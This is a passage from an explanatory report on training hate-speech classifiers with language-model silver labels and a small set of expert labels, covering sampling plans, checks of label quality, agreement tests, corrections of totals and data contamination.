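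This may be because choosing posts by disagreement corrects only a few more labels than choosing them at random. The confidence threshold had kept some of LLaMA's mistakes out of the silver set. Of the human labels chosen by disagreement, 27.3% replaced a wrong silver label, compared with 19.1% of those chosen at random. If those rates hold for the first 200 labels, choosing by disagreement corrects about 55 labels and random choice about 38. That difference of 17 is small in a pool of 2,700 to 5,000 posts, while the silver set gives the student labels for much of the pool at once. With 2,000 human labels, any two rules will pick many of the same posts, because 2,000 posts are 40% to 75% of each pool.

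Some individual differences were larger than the averages suggest. On both transfers to HateXplain, choosing the posts LLaMA was least certain about reached the best label-free score with 800 labels, while random choice needed 1,200 on one and 1,600 on the other. Choosing by disagreement scored about three points higher than random choice on HatEval with 2,000 labels, but almost two points lower on one of the transfers to HateXplain. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* also found that active learning added little.

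Both rules tend to miss systematic errors that the student has already learned. Once BERT has trained on the teacher's labels, it may also give the timetable a 95% chance of being hateful. The disagreement is then 0 and the entropy is still low, so the experts never see the post. Experts should therefore also label some posts on which both models are confident.

LLaMA's confident labels did contain such errors. They were wrong for 7.3% of the posts in Davidson, 24.2% in HatEval and 35.2% in HateXplain, and in HateXplain 99% of the errors were false alarms. The prompts may have caused most of these errors. All ten mention offensive language, and under most of them a post that is offensive but not hateful would count as hate speech. The human labels probably helped in part by correcting errors that a better prompt would have prevented at no extra cost.

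### Where the mixture failed

Shubeli and colleagues did not use HatEval's official test set for their main results. On that set, LLaMA scored 0.763, while BERT trained on silver labels and 2,000 gold ones scored 0.657 or 0.683, depending on the old dataset. They tried only one mix on this set, but it scored below LLaMA no matter how many labels they added.

Tweets with certain hashtags and terms were hateful at different rates in the official training and test sets. The gold labels came from the training set, so BERT may have learned associations from them that did not hold in the test set. LLaMA's prompts included none of the HatEval labels, so it was less exposed to this problem. A platform could face the same problem if it trained a classifier on gold labels from last year's posts and tested it on this year's.

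Mixing labels failed less badly on ToxiGen, the collection of statements written by GPT-3. LLaMA scored 0.915, while the best mixes averaged 0.862 with 2,000 gold labels. Silver labels still helped. When posts were chosen at random, the mix beat gold labels alone by 5.5 points. But the student did not match LLaMA with any amount of human labelling in the study. A team with few enough posts to run LLaMA on all of them would have got better results by using it directly.

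The study chose ToxiGen to address another doubt, that LLaMA 3 may have been trained on the three main datasets, which are older than the model. Meta has not published the training data, so the study repeated the work with OLMo-7B, an open 2024 model whose training data are public. Those data contained between 34% and 60% of the test texts in the three datasets. OLMo-7B's labels gave almost the same results as LLaMA's on these datasets. They also helped on ToxiGen after the researchers removed every statement that matched OLMo's training data, so memorised test posts can't explain the whole benefit.

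A weak teacher is a bigger danger. The much smaller OLMo-1B had an average AUC of 0.654 on the three datasets, and 41% of its confident labels were wrong, compared with 22% of LLaMA's. Mixing its labels with 200 gold ones still beat gold alone by 3.2 points, but with 2,000 gold labels the advantage disappeared. On ToxiGen its AUC was 0.357, so it tended to rank harmless statements above hateful ones. The best mixes with its labels averaged 0.550, while 2,000 gold labels alone gave 0.800. OLMo was also highly confident, with 61% of the posts passing the confidence threshold. Shubeli and colleagues point out that a small labelled sample could have revealed how weak this teacher was before any student was trained on its labels.

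### Can a few hundred expert labels replace the large set?

A report from Google's advertising division takes the argument for expert labels further. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, use the machine's labels only to find posts for experts and then train on the experts' labels alone. Their task was to find ads that break a policy, such as clickbait. The process has four steps:

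1. A language model labels a large number of ads from a written description.
2. A program groups similar ads together, separately for each label, and looks for places where a "clickbait" group overlaps with a "harmless" one.
3. In each overlap it finds pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels and sends them to experts.
4. Some of the experts' labels are used to fine-tune the model and the rest to evaluate it. The tuned model then goes back to step 1, until it stops improving.

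For hate speech, such a pair might be "Typical Ruritanians, late again" and "Typical Ruritanian trains, late again". At least one of the two labels may well be wrong, but if both are right, the pair shows the model exactly where the boundary between hateful and non-hateful text lies.

Krause and Chang compared this with fine-tuning on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. They used two small Gemini models and measured agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa.

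| Model and task | About 100,000 crowd labels | 250–450 expert labels | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 1.8 billion, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved a lot with very little data. The smaller model did about equally well either way. Even the best result is far below the experts' agreement with one another. These experiments used 200 to 400 times less training data. The 10,000-fold figure in the title refers to larger models in Google's own systems, for which the report gives no scores.

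The experiment also changed several things at once. The expert set had better labels, harder examples and a higher share of violations, about 40% instead of 5%. Krause and Chang did not test a few hundred expert labels on randomly chosen ads, so how much their selection method contributed is unknown. The evaluation ads came from the same overlaps as the training ads. This favours a model trained on such cases, and the results are weak evidence of performance on ordinary ads.

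Krause and Chang found that expert labels reliably beat crowdsourced ones only when the experts agree with a kappa above 0.8, which is also hard to achieve for hate speech. Even the Swiss experts in the study by Umansky and colleagues reached an alpha of only 0.73 before discussion. The result supports spending money on good labels for difficult posts, but it doesn't justify discarding silver labels, because Krause and Chang never trained a model on silver and expert labels together.

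### A plan for 500 expert labels

Suppose a team has 20,000 unlabelled posts, of which 10% are hateful, and can pay experts to settle the labels of 500. It wants a small classifier that it can run on millions more. One reasonable way to divide the 500 is this:

| Posts | How the team picks them | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Drawn from the pool before any machine labels it | The final test, and nothing else |
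| 100 | Drawn in the same way | Comparing teachers and prompts, then training |
| 100 | At random from posts the teacher labels "hateful" | Finding false alarms, then training |
| 100 | From posts the teacher labels "not hateful", those with the highest probability of hate | Finding missed hate, then training |

A plain random draw would leave only about 20 hateful posts in the test set. The next section describes better ways to draw it.

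**1. The team should set the test posts aside.** *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* advises keeping gold labels reserved for evaluation out of prompts, fine-tuning and training. Here that rule applies to the 200 test posts. The team should also remove near-copies of those posts from the silver set.

**2. Choosing a teacher.** The team tries a few models and prompts on the first 100 training posts. That should be enough to reject a teacher as poor as OLMo-1B, but not to rank two good ones. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI in science, followed this order. The researchers settled the difficult cases by hand, checked that DeepSeek-V4-Flash could reproduce their labels, and only then used it to label a larger set for training a small classifier. They tested the classifier against these silver labels, so the results show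 how well its labels matched DeepSeek's, but not how often they were correct.

**3. The teacher labels the pool.** If it catches 85% of the 2,000 hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the 18,000 harmless ones, its "hateful" class has 1,700 correct labels and 900 wrong ones, and its "not hateful" class has 17,100 correct and 300 wrong.

**4. The other 200 labels should go to likely mistakes.** Of 100 random posts from the "hateful" class, about 35 will be false alarms. A random 100 from the whole pool would contain only about six wrong labels, counting both false alarms and missed hate. Drawing at random within the class, instead of taking the least certain posts, gives the experts a chance to see confident errors such as the Ruritanian timetable. The second 100 should turn up some of the missed hate, but not the posts that the teacher wrongly labels harmless with high confidence. A team worried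 about a particular dialect or target group should reserve some of these labels for it.

**5. The team can read the mistakes before training on them.** If a third of the false alarms are harmless mentions of one nationality, adding a clause to the prompt could correct hundreds of silver labels, while the gold posts correct only a dozen. The team can check the new prompt on the 100 posts from step 2 and then relabel the pool, which would cost about $22 at the GPT-5.2 price in the TikTok study.

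**6. The classifier trains on the silver posts first, then on all 300 gold training posts.** The evidence for this order comes from other tasks, but it requires nothing extra, and a pooled set would be more than 98% silver. Following Zhu and colleagues, the team can fix the length of the gold stage in advance, so it doesn't have to hold back gold labels to decide when to stop.

**7. Set the cut-off.** The team repeats the last stage five times, leaving out a different fifth each time, so that each of the 100 posts from step 2 is scored by a classifier that did not train on its label, as in confident learning. The team then weights these posts to match the share of hate in the pool and uses their scores to choose the cut-off. The final classifier trains on all 300.

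**8. Final test.** The team uses the 200 test posts once, to score the final classifier, the teacher, a classifier trained only on silver labels and one trained only on the 300 gold posts. It should decide beforehand which one to use, since picking the winner on the test set would inflate the score, as it did for the 0.914 average. If the teacher is far ahead, the team could let the small classifier handle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to the teacher. Small differences mean little, because an accuracy of 90% on 200 posts has a margin of error of about four points either way.

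## How is silver data checked against expert labels?

A team can use expert labels it has set aside to check the silver labels, the classifier trained on them, and any totals computed from them, such as the share of hateful posts on a platform. Passing one check doesn't guarantee passing another. In the earlier 10,000-post example, almost 95% of the labels were correct, yet the teacher labelled 755 posts "hateful" when only 300 were. The opposite happened with the TikTok comments about Islam, where GPT-5.2 came close to the crowdworkers' total but disagreed with many of their labels.

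Each check needs gold labels from a different set of posts.

| What to check | Where to draw the gold sample | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Silver labels | The posts the machine labelled | Precision and recall of the labels |
| Trained classifier | The stream of posts it will sort in practice | Precision and recall at the chosen cut-off |
| Totals | The whole collection that the total describes | The corrected total and its margin of error |

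### Drawing the gold sample

The simplest method is to draw posts at random with equal probability. But when hate is rare, the sample contains little of it, which was the problem with the 200 test posts in the last section's plan.

A team can find more hateful posts by dividing the pool into strata, groups that it samples at different rates. Suppose an old classifier flags 3,000 of the 20,000 posts in the pool. The team draws 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts, and experts find 40 hateful posts among the flagged ones and 5 among the unflagged. Each flagged post in the sample represents 30 flagged posts in the pool, and each unflagged post represents 170 unflagged ones.

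Every score has to use these weights. If the teacher catches 36 of the 40 hateful posts in the flagged group and 3 of the 5 in the unflagged group, its unweighted recall is 39/45, or 87%. Its weighted recall is (36 × 30 + 3 × 170) / (40 × 30 + 5 × 170), or 78%, because each unflagged post represents 170 posts in the pool, while each flagged post represents 30.

A post's eligibility for the sample should not depend on the model being tested, which here is the teacher. The teacher will look worse than it is if the team picks the posts it is least certain about, and better if the team picks only confident labels. The team can still use silver labels as strata, as long as it samples both classes and keeps the sampling weights.

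Experts should label the posts blind, since seeing the machine label may influence their judgement. The team should also shuffle posts from different strata, or the experts may guess that a whole batch came from the "hateful" class. Ocampo and colleagues used a weaker form of blinding, in which the person who settled disagreements saw both labels, but in random order and without their sources.

The gold labels need checking too. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, an expert relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd's answers, and agreed with the crowd on 96% of the comments that the crowdworkers had labelled unanimously. The expert's average kappa with individual crowdworkers was 0.65, compared with 0.47 between crowdworkers. This supports using the crowd's majority vote as the gold standard, although 120 comments is a small sample.

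The test posts must not be used for training or for writing the prompt. Even using them only to choose among finished prompts can inflate the score. If ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 85% and their mistakes are independent, the best will score about 89% on 200 test posts by luck alone. Prompts for the same model share many mistakes, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

### Why recall is harder to measure than precision

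If experts read 200 posts that a machine labelled "hateful" and confirm 150 of the labels, the estimated precision is 75%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or 6 percentage points.

To measure recall, the team has to find the hateful posts that the machine missed. In the 10,000-post example, the machine correctly flagged 270 hateful posts and labelled 9,245 posts "not hateful". If experts read 500 of those 9,245 at random and find 2 hateful ones, the best estimate is that the machine missed 37 in all. But the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%, or about 5 to 133 missed posts, so recall could be anywhere from 67% (270/403) to 98% (270/275). If the experts read 2,000 posts and found 6 hateful ones, the range would still be 82% to 96%.

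When a random sample of *n* posts contains no missed cases, the true rate of missed cases could still be as high as about 3/*n*. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 checked 500 of the 251,928 comments that the filter had discarded and found no mistakes. Even if GPT-5.2 was right about all 500, the filter could still have wrongly discarded up to about 0.6% of the comments, or about 1,500.

Sampling by strata helps only partly. The team could read 250 of the 1,000 "not hateful" posts that another classifier rates most likely to be hateful, and 250 of the other 8,245. It would probably find more of the missed hate. But even if the second sample contained none, the machine could still have missed about 99 hateful posts among those 8,245.

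### What agreement scores can and can't show

Researchers often measure agreement between silver and gold labels with Cohen's kappa. Kappa depends on how common hate is, even if the machine's error rates stay the same. The machine in the 10,000-post example has a kappa of 0.49, but the same error rates would give 0.85 on a set where half the posts are hateful.

Kappa also depends on the classes, so a kappa that is good for one task may be poor for another. Ocampo and colleagues had OLMo2-32B, an open model from 2025, sort claims into three classes by whether they needed fact-checking. Its kappa with a human annotator was 0.37 and rose to 0.48 when they merged two classes.

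The F1 score has no natural threshold for acceptable performance either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that nobody can say whether an F1 of 0.6 is enough to replace human annotators, so they propose comparing the model with individual annotators instead.

### The alternative annotator test

The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same posts, usually 50 to 100 of them. It works as follows:

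1. Leave out one annotator, say Anna.
2. For each post, work out what share of the remaining annotators agree with the machine, and what share agree with Anna.
3. Count how often the machine does at least as well as Anna, and how often Anna does at least as well as the machine. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the machine's figure is significantly higher than Anna's minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of machine labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are trained and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
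5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The machine passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Two of the three annotators called the Ruritanian post hateful. Suppose the machine did too. When the team leaves out the dissenter, the machine does better because it agrees with both remaining annotators, while the dissenter agrees with neither. When the team leaves out one of the other two, the result is a tie because the machine and that annotator each agree with one of the remaining annotators.

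The outcome can depend on the allowance. Suppose that on 100 posts the machine does better than Anna on 8, worse on 12 and equally well on 80. The figures in step 3 are then 88% for the machine and 92% for Anna. With an allowance of 0.1, the machine does not win against her (p = 0.09), but with 0.2 it wins easily. A machine that is slightly worse than every expert can therefore pass, so a team should choose the allowance before seeing the results.

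Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets, none of them about hate speech, with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. At least one model passed on nine of the ten, in some cases only after the prompt was changed.

When some classes are rare, a model can pass the test by mostly giving the common label. On one task, people gave the top score to 89% of the texts, and a small Mistral model passed because it also gave that score very often. Similarly, a model that never flagged hate would tie with the annotators on nearly every post. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to posts whose majority label is rare. But in a random sample of 100 posts with 3 hateful ones, this weighting reduces the effective sample size to about 12, so a team testing a hate-speech labeller would need to include extra hateful posts.

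With only one expert, the team can still test whether the machine or a group of non-experts agrees more often with that expert. Weak non-experts would make this version of the test easy to pass, so Calderon and colleagues advise publishing details about the annotators and their labels. For subjective tasks such as hate speech, they suggest giving extra weight to posts that only one annotator flagged, or to annotators from minority groups.

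### A newer test that no model passed on hate speech

Many hate-speech datasets come from large crowds in which each person labelled only a few posts. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to such data in *AltRA-Test*. They take three human labels for each post, replace one at random with the machine's, and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after. They repeat this on many random resamples of the posts. The machine passes if they can be confident that disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by less than 10%.

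Omar and colleagues tested 11 models on Measuring-Hate-Speech, one of their 20 datasets, in which each annotator had labelled about six of the evaluated posts. None of the models passed, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra from 2026. The human alpha was 0.53, and the margin allowed it to fall to about 0.48. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels, alpha was at most 0.51, which is within the margin, so the model presumably failed because a sample of 300 posts left too much uncertainty. With GPT-5.6 Luna's labels, alpha was at most 0.42, well below the limit.

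The test is harder to pass when labels are yes-or-no than when there are more classes. In simulations with 200 items, a machine that was better than the human annotators passed 82% of the time with two classes and at least 98% with four or more. A failure on a small sample is therefore weak evidence against the silver labels.

A pass can also hide poor agreement with one group. Omar and colleagues tested models on DICES-350, a set of conversations that people had rated for safety. Four models passed against all the annotators pooled together, but three of those four, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed against Latinx annotators alone.

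The test is almost meaningless when human agreement is very low. When the simulated people had an alpha below 0.05, a machine that labelled at random passed 62% to 92% of the time. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, which would rule out most of the labels for reclaimed slurs discussed earlier.

Neither test can detect a mistake that the machine shares with the annotators. A pass means the machine is about as good as one more person from the same pool, so passing against crowdworkers doesn't show it can replace an expert panel.

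### Correcting a total

Someone who wants only a total doesn't need every label to be right. If *a* is the share of hateful posts that the machine misses and *b* is the share of harmless posts that it flags, then

true share = (silver share − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It is the earlier formula for the silver probability, solved for *p*. In the 10,000-post example the silver share is 7.55%, *a* is 10% and *b* is 5%, so the true share is 0.0255/0.85, or 3%.

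The corrected share is very sensitive to *b* when hate is rare. If the team had estimated *b* at 4% instead of 5%, the corrected share would be 4.1%, and at 6% it would be 1.8%. The error rates also have to come from similar posts, because rates measured on a benchmark or during a quieter news week may not apply.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, can estimate a share without estimating the two rates separately. Experts label a random sample, and the team adds the average difference between the labels in that sample (gold minus silver) to the silver share of the whole collection.

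Suppose the machine labels 8% of all posts hateful. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the machine flags 83 and the experts flag 48, so the silver share exceeds the expert share by 3.5 points. Subtracting 3.5 points from 8% gives a corrected share of 4.5%. The experts' labels alone would have given 4.8%, but the method adjusts for the sample having a slightly higher share of machine-flagged posts (8.3%) than the whole collection.

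The more often the silver labels are wrong, the less they help. If the sample contains 38 false alarms and 3 misses, the margin of error is 1.2 points, barely better than the 1.3 points from the gold labels alone. If it contains only two of each, the margin is 0.4 points.

### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method that can also handle strata. Each post gets a corrected value:

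*g* + (*R*/*π*) × (*Y* − *g*).

Here *g* is a prediction of the gold label, based on the silver label and anything else known about the post, and *Y* is the gold label. *R* is 1 if an expert read the post and 0 otherwise, and *π* is the probability that the team selects the post for an expert to read. A separate model makes the predictions. It is trained on the gold posts in several rounds, so that it never makes a prediction for a post whose gold label it was trained on.

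In the simplest case, *g* is the silver label. Suppose experts read one post in 20, so that *π* is 0.05, and the machine has wrongly flagged 20 harmless posts. On average, experts read one of them. The 19 unread posts keep a value of 1, and the one they read gets 1 + 20 × (0 − 1), or −19. The 20 values add up to 0, the correct number of hateful posts. A value of −19 is not a meaningful label for a single post, so the method corrects totals and comparisons but not individual labels.

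The method works even if the silver labels are badly biased, as long as the team knows *π* for every post and *π* is never zero, so the team can't skip all the posts that look harmless. The gold labels also have to be correct, and the whole collection has to be available when the team draws the sample.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on several datasets using 100 gold labels and silver labels from Flan-UL2, a Google model from 2023. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, in the estimated share of each class.

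| Task | Flan-UL2's accuracy | Silver labels only | Gold labels only | Both, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, two classes | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Toxicity, two classes | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate, six classes | 35.9% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The correction removed nearly all of the bias. For toxicity, the 95% confidence intervals from silver labels alone never contained the true share, while the corrected intervals contained it 94.8% of the time. But for toxicity and hate, the corrected estimates were hardly better than those from the 100 gold labels alone. Flan-UL2 labelled poorly on those tasks, and a stronger model should help more.

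### When the choice of model changes the conclusion

Many studies use labels to compare groups, for example to test whether one party's accounts attract more hateful comments than another's. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often silver labels lead to a different conclusion from gold ones. They relabelled data for 37 tasks, three of them on hate speech, using 18 models from the Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families and at least five prompts per task.

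They then ran 2,361 comparisons, each between two groups of texts, once with gold labels and again with each set of silver labels. They counted a silver conclusion as wrong if it showed a significant difference where the gold labels showed none, missed a difference found with the gold labels, or reversed its direction. The risk of a wrong conclusion was about 31% for the largest models and 50% for the smallest. These figures give equal weight to comparisons with and without a difference in the gold data.

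A dishonest researcher could introduce much worse errors by choosing a model and prompt that give the desired result, and readers of the finished study would be unlikely to notice. In 94.4% of the comparisons with no significant difference in the gold data, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where the gold data did show a significant difference, at least one combination reversed it in 68.3% of cases.

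Baumann and colleagues found that the task explained 21% of the variation in risk, the model's performance 8% and the choice of prompt less than 1%. Errors were most common near the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05, where nearly 70% of conclusions were wrong. The headline figure therefore somewhat overstates the problem, because a change from 0.049 to 0.051 counts as a wrong conclusion even though the evidence has hardly changed. But the researchers had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so the risk may be higher for ordinary hate-speech data.

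Human labels protected best against false differences. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, the rate of false differences was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers added uncorrected silver labels. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning also controlled false differences, but they increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points because they rely on a gold sample that may be too small to reveal a modest difference between groups.

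Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried. A team comparing groups should also draw enough gold posts from each group, because a correction based on the overall error rate won't remove a bias against one group.

### Functional tests

A random gold sample may contain no examples of a rare kind of mistake. Functional tests target such mistakes with short posts that each check one ability. Later tests followed the design of HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published for English in 2021. The team chose HateCheck's tests after reviewing research and interviewing people at non-governmental organisations. Some tests use hate phrased as a question or through a negation, and others use harmless posts that look similar, such as ones that quote hate to condemn it.

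Most of the posts come from templates with a gap for a group's name, so the correct label is known in advance. Scoring each kind of post separately can reveal faults that an average would hide, such as Llama 3's errors on posts that oppose hate. But the mix of posts is artificial, so the scores can't be used to estimate how many false alarms a classifier would raise on a real platform.

*SEAHateCheck* extended the idea to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Translators corrected machine translations of 655 templates per language, and the team filled in the templates' blanks with local groups and slurs. Three native speakers then judged each post in a subset of 16,415. The team kept a post only if all three gave the intended label and none found it unnatural or dependent on context. That left 13,579 gold cases, or 83%.

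The team also had a language model, SEA-LION v2.1, write 19,802 silver cases, giving it three to five gold cases as examples in each prompt. They chose this model partly because it refused fewer requests. The silver cases were about 50% longer than the gold ones. The team intended them to contain more everyday language, which translated templates often lack.

Native speakers checked only 400 of the silver cases, 100 in each language. They also judged control posts, including some from the wrong functional test, to show whether they could tell the tests apart. A sample of 400 is large enough to estimate overall quality to within about five points. But with 22 functional tests in four languages, it includes only four or five of the about 225 silver cases for each test in each language. If a model does badly on the Thai posts that oppose hate, for example, the check can't show whether the problem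 is in the model or the test cases. Anyone relying on such a result should first have native speakers read more of those cases.

### Silver test labels and texts the teacher has seen

Testing the student on a held-out part of the silver set measures how well it imitates the teacher, as with the machine-labelled part of SOLID's test set. In the 10,000-post example, a student that copied all the teacher's labels, including the mistakes, would have an F1 of 1 on hate. A perfect classifier would flag only the 300 hateful posts, 270 of which have the silver label "hateful". Against the silver labels, its precision would be 90%, its recall 36% and its F1 0.51.

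Silver test labels are still useful for finding faults in training. If a student can't reproduce its teacher's labels, the training set may be too small or the settings may be wrong. The team needs gold labels to check whether the labels the student reproduces are correct.

Gold labels can also overstate a teacher's accuracy if they were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. Suppose the training data included half of a benchmark's posts and their labels, and the teacher labels 98% of those posts correctly but only 80% of the others. It scores 89% overall, nine points higher than it would on new posts.

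The alternative annotator test does not protect against models that have memorised the labels. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the majority label gets the highest possible score on their measure for comparing models, so one that had memorised those labels would do equally well. They tried to limit the risk by using mostly recent, little-known datasets and one available only on request, but they acknowledge that some of their data may have been in the models' training sets.

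Old public hate-speech sets are at high risk of being in a model's training data. Llama 3 may have been trained on HateCheck, and OLMo's training data contained many of the test texts that Shubeli and colleagues used. Finding a text there doesn't prove that its label was there too, or that the model memorized it. Few companies publish enough about their training data for anyone else to check for this overlap.

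The most practical option is to collect new posts and have people label them, as the TikTok team did. The posts may have been public when the model was trained, but the new labels were not. A team should keep the test labels private for as long as it needs them, and avoid including them as examples in prompts to a commercial model. It can also reword some old benchmark posts without changing their meaning. If the teacher does much worse on the reworded posts, it may have memorised the originals, or it may just be sensitive to wording.
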